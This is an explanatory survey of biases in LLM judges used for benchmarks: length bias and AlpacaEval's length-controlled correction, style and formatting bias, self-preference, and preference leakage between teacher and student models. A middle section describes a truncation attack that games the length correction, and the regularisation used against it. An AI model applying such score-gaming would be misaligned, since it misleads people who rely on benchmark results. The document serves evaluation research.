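In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer answers made longer by repetition alone. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and put the new version in front of the old one, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's first Claude model each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2. GPT-4's preference for longer answers on ordinary requests is therefore probably due more to extra content, or to padding that is harder to spot, than to simple repetition.

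Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4 Turbo. They treat the quality *Q* that a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H$$

*D* is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. *H* is information mass, which usually grows with length. It is measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information in the answer a reader couldn't have predicted from the instruction.

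They tested the idea by changing one part at a time. An answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written in response to a request for detail won more often than ordinary ones, and those written in response to a request for brevity won less often. The judge seems to reward additional content as long as it is relevant and consistent.

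But additional content isn't always useful. One AlpacaEval instruction asks whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. Hu and colleagues generated an answer of more than 575 words, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the much shorter reference answer, but people preferred the reference. Conditional entropy can't explain people's preference, because it measures how much information an answer contains and not how much of it the user needed.

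On harder tasks, the extra words may be useful. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at different levels of quality. The better output was longer in 99.3 percent of the human comparisons, but annotators chose it only 66.9 percent of the time. Always choosing the longer output would therefore have identified the better one far more often than the annotators did. The researchers then regenerated outputs to reverse the difference in length and asked annotators to judge the pairs again, but they acknowledge that this doesn't isolate length either, because a weak output may gain useful analysis when it becomes longer.

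Length bias is hard to measure from the judge's verdicts alone. Better models' answers may be longer because they contain more useful information, and then even a perfect judge would usually choose the longer answer.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of one of two outcomes. For each model, they fit a formula that predicts the judge's preference on instruction *x*:

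$$q = \sigma\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here *m* is the tested model and *b* the reference model. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. The three terms inside it have different jobs:

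- **The model term** is the general advantage of one model over the other.
- **The length term** depends on Δ*ₓ*, the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the reference answer. Dividing by *s*, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The weight *φ* measures how strongly length influences the verdicts on this model.
- **The instruction term** allows for the fact that some requests are harder than others for the reference model. *γₓ* measures that difficulty, and the *ψ* values determine how much it matters for each model.

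Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length weight is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which *σ* converts to a 55 percent chance of winning. To remove the effect of length, we set the difference in length to zero, which leaves −0.4, or a 40 percent chance. According to the formula, the model's slight lead came entirely from its longer answers.

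The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off at 1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because additional length should bring diminishing benefits. The table continues the example with and without tanh.

| Extra length, in standard deviations | Chance of winning with tanh | Chance of winning without tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 59% | 77% |
| 5 | 60% | 97% |

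Without it, the formula would predict that a sufficiently long answer wins almost every time, however poor it is.

The formula also keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. First, the win rates of the model and the reference add up to 100 percent. Swapping the two changes the sign of all three terms, since tanh(−*u*) = −tanh(*u*), so the sum in the example becomes −0.21. Because *σ*(−*u*) = 1 − *σ*(*u*), the win rate changes from 55 to 45 percent. Second, comparing a model's answers with themselves gives 50 percent, because every difference is zero and *σ*(0) = 0.5.

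The final score leaves out the length term and averages the predictions over all *N* = 805 instructions:

$$W_{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The reference model is always the same, so its values can be combined with those of the tested model. That leaves three values to estimate per model and one per instruction, or 1,165 values for 120 models, with 96,600 verdicts to estimate them from. The group estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models together, and then fitted each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

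The regression can also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would do against each other, even if the judge never compared them. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, but Xu and colleagues found that the same judge's preferences sometimes form cycles.

The correction applies only to the total. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that it changes no individual verdict, so a developer who reads the judge's decisions will still find the ones that length influenced.

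### What the correction changed

The table shows the six models' scores before and after the correction.

| Model | Win rate: detailed | Ordinary | Concise | Length-controlled: detailed | Ordinary | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
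| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's usual example, had the largest drop in range, from 41 points to 10. Mixtral's range fell from 11 points to less than 1. But the range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 14 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Because most scores had risen, the changes were still smaller relative to the scores. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the score, fell from 25 to 10 percent. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something important.

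Scores mostly rose because GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers are long, averaging 2,049 characters, and most other models had lost points for writing less. These are some of the changes on the March 2024 leaderboard.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
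| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | down 12 |

Before the correction, the three open models with long answers ranked above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. Afterwards, Claude was at least 10 points ahead of each. Dubois and colleagues found the biggest losses among open models that developers had tuned on preferences, and they consider this consistent with those models having exploited the bias. The losses don't show that developers exploited it deliberately, since ordinary preference training also tends to lengthen answers. Guanaco-13B fell the most places in the table, but this means little because a difference of half a point amounted to twelve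 places at the bottom of the leaderboard.

The correction raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models that appeared in both rankings, closing two-thirds of the gap to perfect agreement. The evidence that this is a true improvement is only moderately strong. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, gave a *p*-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The group also used agreement with Arena to compare several possible corrections, which may slightly overstate the improvement from the best one.

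If the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. The voters probably like longer answers too, so if GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length only as much as they did, removing its effect should have made the ranking less like theirs. A partial correction might match their ranking even better.

### Simpler corrections and the truncation attack

AlpacaEval's users had suggested two other corrections. One, the length-balanced win rate, is the average of two win rates: one for instructions where the tested model's answer is longer than the reference, and one for those where it is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 725 instructions and wins 60 percent of them, and writes the shorter one on 80 and wins 30 percent. Its ordinary win rate is 57 percent, and its length-balanced win rate is 45 percent. The length-balanced rate is less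 stable because half of it depends on only 80 verdicts, and it becomes even less stable as the smaller group shrinks.

The length-normalised win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a number that depends on the average difference in length. This is simple, but the result isn't a true win rate, because two models' scores against each other needn't add up to 100.

Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on three measures. Sensitivity to prompts is the relative standard deviation across concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The last column shows how many points a cheater could gain by attacking the correction.

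| Score | Sensitivity to prompts | Correlation with Arena | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

In the attack, the cheater cuts most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the reference answer and about as long. The model then loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever the lengths match. A simple regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win easily if all its answers were longer. Applied to GPT-4's answers, the attack produced an ordinary win rate of 3.7 percent, which the regression raised to 25.9 percent.

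The length-balanced score is even easier to manipulate. It averages the win rates of two groups of answers, those shorter than the reference and those longer. If a model gives mostly short answers that almost always lose and a few good longer ones that almost always win, its score is close to 50 percent.

To limit the damage, Dubois and colleagues added regularisation, a penalty for making the length weight *φ* large. The regression then attributes poor results first to a weak model, and only the remainder to length. This reduced the manipulated model's score from 25.9 to 12.2 percent, with almost no effect on other models. The remaining gain of 8.5 points is considerable, but nobody would have profited from the attack, because the versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard scored between 30.2 and 50 percent with their answers intact.

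### Objections to the corrected score

Asking a model for longer or shorter answers could still change its corrected score. For *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama 3 8B to obey word limits and then tested it on AlpacaEval. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending on the limit. At the best setting, it scored level with Mistral Medium, a much stronger model.

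"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" argues that many requests have no single right length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages for a school project. The paper therefore adds a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The shortest of three strong models' answers sets the limit and serves as the reference. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and GPT-4 judges the rest.

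The word limit stops models from gaining by writing more, but it makes the score depend heavily on whether they stay within it. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46.1 percent of the instructions and won 29.9 percent of all comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on only 10.2 percent and won 38.5 percent. Among answers within the limit, however, GPT-4 Turbo won about 55 percent and Llama about 43 percent. The overall score is useful to someone who needs a 100-word product description, but it is a weaker measure of which model writes better.

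Hu and colleagues object to correcting scores after the judge has seen answers of different lengths. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sets of reference answers in different length ranges, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. AdapAlpaca compares each tested answer with a reference from the same range. The researchers also asked people to judge both the standard pairs and the length-matched ones. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's answers won with each of three prompts.

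| Prompt | People, standard pairs | Length-controlled score | People, matched pairs | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Expert prompt | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled scores estimate what would happen at equal length, so people's verdicts on the matched pairs are a better standard for judging them than verdicts on the standard pairs. The average gap on the matched pairs is under 6 points. Hu and colleagues regard the average gap of 16 points on the standard pairs as evidence of a basic flaw, but that comparison is unfair because the answers people read in those pairs differed in length.

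The length-controlled score still appears to underrate the expert-prompt answers. People preferred these answers 58.9 percent of the time even against references of similar length, so they were apparently better and not only longer. Their length-controlled score was 49.4 percent, which shows no advantage over the references. When a prompt makes every answer both longer and better, the regression has little basis for separating the two effects.

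AdapAlpaca came within about a point of people's verdicts, but it had an easier task because the judge and the people compared the same pairs. It is weaker as a leaderboard because a model that writes 150-word answers and one that writes 500-word answers are compared with different reference answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 Turbo may also write worse reference answers when it has to reach 900 words or keep to 200.

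The method is more useful for checking whether training has improved a model or only made it wordier. Hu and colleagues tested the Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's answers from 184 to 267 words and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. Most of that gain remained on AdapAlpaca, where the win rate rose by 7.0 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca.

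Reasonable corrections for length can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *Pinned and Still Unstable* checked some AlpacaEval results in two ways, by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 25 percent and by fitting a logistic adjustment for each model. With Anthropic's Haiku as the judge, Google's Flash-Lite ranked above Flash on the matched pairs but below it after the adjustment.

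### Length bias in newer judges

In April 2026 Soumik compared five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut by a program to roughly 40 percent of its length. A good judge should not prefer the padded answers, but should prefer the complete ones. The table gives the share of padded pairs on which each judge chose the longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the shorter. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1.

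| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of the other pairs, so Claude's apparent bias against padding didn't stop it from choosing longer answers when the extra length was useful. Its score of −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. The Gemini and Llama scores are harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have led the two Gemini judges to favour it, but this wouldn't explain Llama's score.

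*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, includes pairs of answers that people considered equally good. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini's preference for length was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker.

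Reward models, which score answers during training, can also favor either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on solutions to school mathematics problems. One, built on a small model called DeBERTa, identified the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5 percent when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

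Norman and colleagues disagree with most of this. In their test of 21 judges on MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011) for every judge. They note that they used only one set of grading instructions. The result is surprising even for unbiased judges, because stronger models often write more and should win more often, so the measure may be missing something. Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, found in October that verbosity biased all five of the 2026 LLM judges they tested. But their test altered the better of the two answers, so it doesn't necessarily show that these judges reward length. The judges may have marked down a good answer for becoming wordy.

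These judges differ too much for a length correction fitted to one to work for another. The length weights on AlpacaEval's leaderboard describe only GPT-4 Turbo, so a developer who switches to Llama or Claude as the judge has to refit the regression on the new judge's verdicts. Some later benchmarks have the correction built in. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Arena-Hard-v2 adds length as a feature to the Bradley-Terry model that turns its verdicts into scores.

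Another option is to equalise the lengths before judging, as Zarei and colleagues did with summaries of *Guardian* articles. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The group then set a target of 10 percent of the article's length. A program counted the words, gave the model the size of the error, and repeated this until the summary was within a tenth of the target. The longer summary then won 57 percent of the time.

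GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, came close enough to the requested length in 60 percent of its first drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in only 7 percent, so repeated attempts were needed. After up to 100 attempts per article, all but 4 of the 800 summaries met the target. Setting a target length works for summaries because a newspaper or website often has a fixed amount of space. It would be harder to justify for AlpacaEval's requests, where deciding how much to write is part of answering well.

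## Bias toward style, formatting and related models

AlpacaEval's correction removes only the effect of answer length. LLM judges also respond to formatting, grammar and tone, and they may favour their own answers or those of models trained on their output. If so, Vicuna had an advantage, because it was trained on ChatGPT's output and judged by GPT-4.

### Errors of fact and errors of style

When only one of two answers contained a list, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge chose that answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Claude and 61 percent for crowdworkers, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. Answers with lists are often longer, though, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, so these figures don't isolate how much GPT-4 rewards the formatting itself. Measuring that requires an experiment that controls the content of the answers.

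Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 questions from the Vicuna Team. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some imitated the mistakes of a person learning English. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Each kind of answer was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand. People and models then compared the versions in pairs, and the results were used to give each version an Elo rating.

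| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

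GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. It also rated answers with major errors above correct answers in poor grammar. Its ratings imply it would choose the answer with major errors over the correct one in poor grammar about 63 percent of the time, while the experts' ratings imply they would choose the correct one 78 percent of the time.

GPT-4 could detect factual errors. Its ratings imply that, between two long, grammatical answers, it would prefer the correct one to the one with major errors 97 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the experts and 59 percent for the crowdworkers. It had more trouble when the more accurate answer was shorter or less grammatical. In some explanations, it pointed out the errors in the longer answer but still chose it. The prompt had asked it to consider the level of detail, so part of this preference came from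 following instructions.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This considerably improved GPT-4's judgement of accuracy but did not significantly change the crowdworkers' judgement of it.

### Polished answers that miss the request

An answer can also be accurate and well written but fail to do what the user asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLMBar benchmark to test whether judges can detect this failure. In each of its 419 pairs, only one answer follows the instruction. The researchers drew 100 pairs from existing collections of human preferences, editing or discarding any without an objectively better answer, and designed the other 319 to mislead judges.

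The most common way to create a misleading answer was to find a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a better writer's answer to the second served as the misleading one. Suppose a user asks for three uses of copper, and the similar instruction asks for three facts about its history. A polished history of copper wouldn't help this user, but a careless judge might prefer it to a plain list of uses.

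With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5 percent of the ordinary pairs and 73.1 percent of the misleading ones. Human experts agreed with each other on 95 percent of a sample of 60 misleading pairs. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, but this is weak evidence about its ability, because the researchers had used its verdicts to find the hardest pairs. Pairs that fool ChatGPT may also be unusually hard for GPT-4, so GPT-4 would probably score above 73.1 percent on polished but unhelpful answers in general.

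The prompt substantially affected GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs. A few explicit rules, such as putting instruction following ahead of other qualities, raised it to 80.8 percent. Having GPT-4 also write its own answer and a list of criteria before judging raised it to 82.8 percent. With the same rules, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered accuracy to 76.6 percent, because it often focused on the superficial strengths of the more polished answer.

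Two reward models from AlpacaFarm did much worse on these pairs. The one trained on human preferences chose correctly 38 percent of the time and the one trained on simulated preferences 31 percent, while random guessing would score 50 percent. A chat model trained to maximize the score from either reward model could learn to sound helpful at the expense of following instructions.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much different faults lower a model's score. They altered the answers a tuned version of Llama 3 8B gave to Arena-Hard-Auto, an LLM-judged benchmark of 500 difficult questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the altered answers.

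| Change to every answer | Fall in score, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model with a win rate of 50 percent would thus drop to about 44 percent with a factual error in every answer, and to 2 percent with a sarcastic tone. Sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error only one, so the table doesn't show how much weight the judge gives to style relative to truth. Still, 13 percent is a small penalty because the errors were serious, such as changing a condition that always holds to one that never does.

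Feuer and colleagues also had judges score style, correctness and three other qualities alongside their overall verdict. Across the models, the style ranking had a Spearman correlation of 1 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.91 for correctness and 0.10 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style the most weight. This is weaker evidence than the altered answers, because the same judge produced all the scores together and might have raised an answer's style score because it liked the answer overall.

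### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Rankings based on human votes have a similar problem, since people respond to formatting too. In August 2024 LMSYS added style control to Chatbot Arena. It extends the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, and *σ* turns the sum into a probability, as in AlpacaEval's length correction. Each *z* is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature, which is either their length or their number of headings, lists or bold passages. For example, answers of 600 and 400 tokens give 200/1,000, or 0.2, before the program puts the features on a common scale. The weights *γ* measure how strongly voters respond to each feature. The program estimates *β* and *γ* together from all the votes, then ranks the models by *β* alone.

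Length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell several places, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

This correction is observational, because LMSYS analysed the answers voters happened to see and didn't vary their style by experiment. If a model that uses many headings also explains each step more carefully, the regression may attribute votes to the headings that were really due to the explanations, and so lower the model's score too much. Only an experiment that changes the formatting and keeps the content the same could separate the two effects.

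People also disagree about whether formatting should count at all. Someone following a recipe may reasonably prefer numbered steps. The style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if the two answers looked alike, while the ordinary ranking is closer to what people would choose to use.

### Does GPT-4 favour its own answers?

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish self-preference. A controlled test was difficult because they couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

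Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a much larger set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. They took the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's self-preference. It was the highest value among the eight judges tested, followed by those of Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B.

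That measure can show a large bias where none exists, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. If GPT-4's answer is really better in 90 of 100 comparisons and people make a mistake 10 percent of the time, they will vote for the other model's answer 18 times, 9 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with only 9 of those 18 votes but with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4, so its bias score would be 0.49.

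These assumptions aren't extreme. Two people with that error rate would agree 82 percent of the time, about as often as the human judges of MT-Bench did. GPT-4 was also far stronger than most of the models it was compared with, and people preferred its answer in 88 percent of the pairs behind the 0.52. Mistaken votes could therefore account for much or all of the result.

### Separating bias from quality

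To separate bias from quality, a study can keep the judge and the question the same and change the author of the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how strongly the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured again. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for an answer, self-preference is the average of

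$$s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will often vote for its own mistakes, but just as often for other models' mistakes, so the difference between the two rates is zero. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval's instructions, where three other models decided which answers were worse.

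| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over other models' worse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, which is why it looks the most biased by the simple measure in the middle column. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes, but more than half of its remaining tendency to favor its own worse answers did not appear when it judged other models' answers.

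Across all nine datasets, Roytburg and colleagues attribute only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference to anything beyond ordinary errors of judgement. That average includes many small models, but developers usually choose the strongest judge they can afford, and in the Qwen family the stronger judges had more real self-preference. GPT-4 was an exception on news summaries, where it showed the opposite of self-preference.

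Another solution is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged answers from all four. If *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *f*, the bias is

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

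or the support a family gets from its own judge, minus the average support it gets from the other three. Yi shows why this comparison is needed. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent support, which looks perfectly neutral, but the other judges gave the same answers only 42.1 percent. The Yi judge had therefore added 7.6 points to a weak model's score.

All four judges favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. The effect did not shrink when the analysis included human verdicts on a sample of the answers. The judges were not very good, and they reversed 55 percent of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The study counted those reversals as ties, which may have hidden some of the bias. Stronger judges could give quite different figures.

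### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that a judge recognises its own writing. According to Roytburg and colleagues, an earlier study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues found that models' ability to recognise their own summaries correlated with their preference for them. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 didn't favour themselves. They voted for their own inferior summaries 47 to 50 percent of the time and for other models' inferior summaries 67 to 70 percent of the time.

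Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that judges prefer text they find probable. They measure this with perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 1.41. A more predictable text has a lower perplexity, and 1 is the minimum. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, because it writes by choosing probable tokens.

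Most of the judges the researchers could test rated low-perplexity answers more highly, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. When perplexity was the same, most judges rated their own answers about the same as other models' answers. This suggests that they prefer familiar text, rather than recognising their own answers and favouring them. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they haven't shown that familiarity explains its preferences.

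Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern between related models. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers a probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since some answers might be both more predictable and better. If familiarity is the cause, it could also help explain why GPT-4 penalized poor grammar so heavily in Wu and Aji's study, because language models assign ungrammatical text a low probability.

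Telling the judge who wrote an answer can bias the score, separately from any effect of style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, so the judges couldn't recognise an author by writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had actually made it.

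With written answers, hiding the names of the models that wrote them does little to solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, while removing the detailed grading criteria didn't weaken it. The results are compatible if labels matter most when the judge has no familiar wording to respond to.

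### When the judge is related to the teacher

If judges prefer familiar text, they may also prefer the answers of their students, the models trained on their answers, which learned to write in the same way. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three students differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

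Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*. The preference leakage score for two teachers simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own student a 60 percent win rate against the other's student. Each student then gets 40 percent from the other judge, and the score is 20 percent. If both judges gave the same win rates, the score would be zero. The table shows the scores on AlpacaEval 2's instructions.

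| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 2.3% |

In the first two rows, the choice of judge could easily decide which student won. The third row is harder to interpret. Perhaps neither judge was biased, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that each favored the other's student as much as its own. The score would not detect a preference that both judges shared.

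The effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and it did not clearly vanish below any amount. Preference training on the judge's verdicts produced much less leakage than training on its answers. The preference persisted when a Mistral model trained on a judge's answers wrote the data for a new student, with an average score still around 20 percent.

The most relevant case for Alpaca and Vicuna is one where the teacher and the judge are different models from the same company. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score on AlpacaEval fell from 18.4 to 7.6 percent. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.2 percent. So any advantage Alpaca and Vicuna had with GPT-4 as the judge was probably much smaller than that of a student judged by its own teacher. Models trained on GPT-4's own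 answers, such as those tuned on GPT4-Alpaca, could have benefited more.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage in existing results. They had GPT-4 judge pairs in which one answer came from a related student such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and compared its verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly chose the other model's. Mistakes in those votes could have raised or lowered this figure, depending on how often the students won. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

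The evidence from public rankings is weaker. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. A difference that small could have many causes, including the length of Vicuna's answers.

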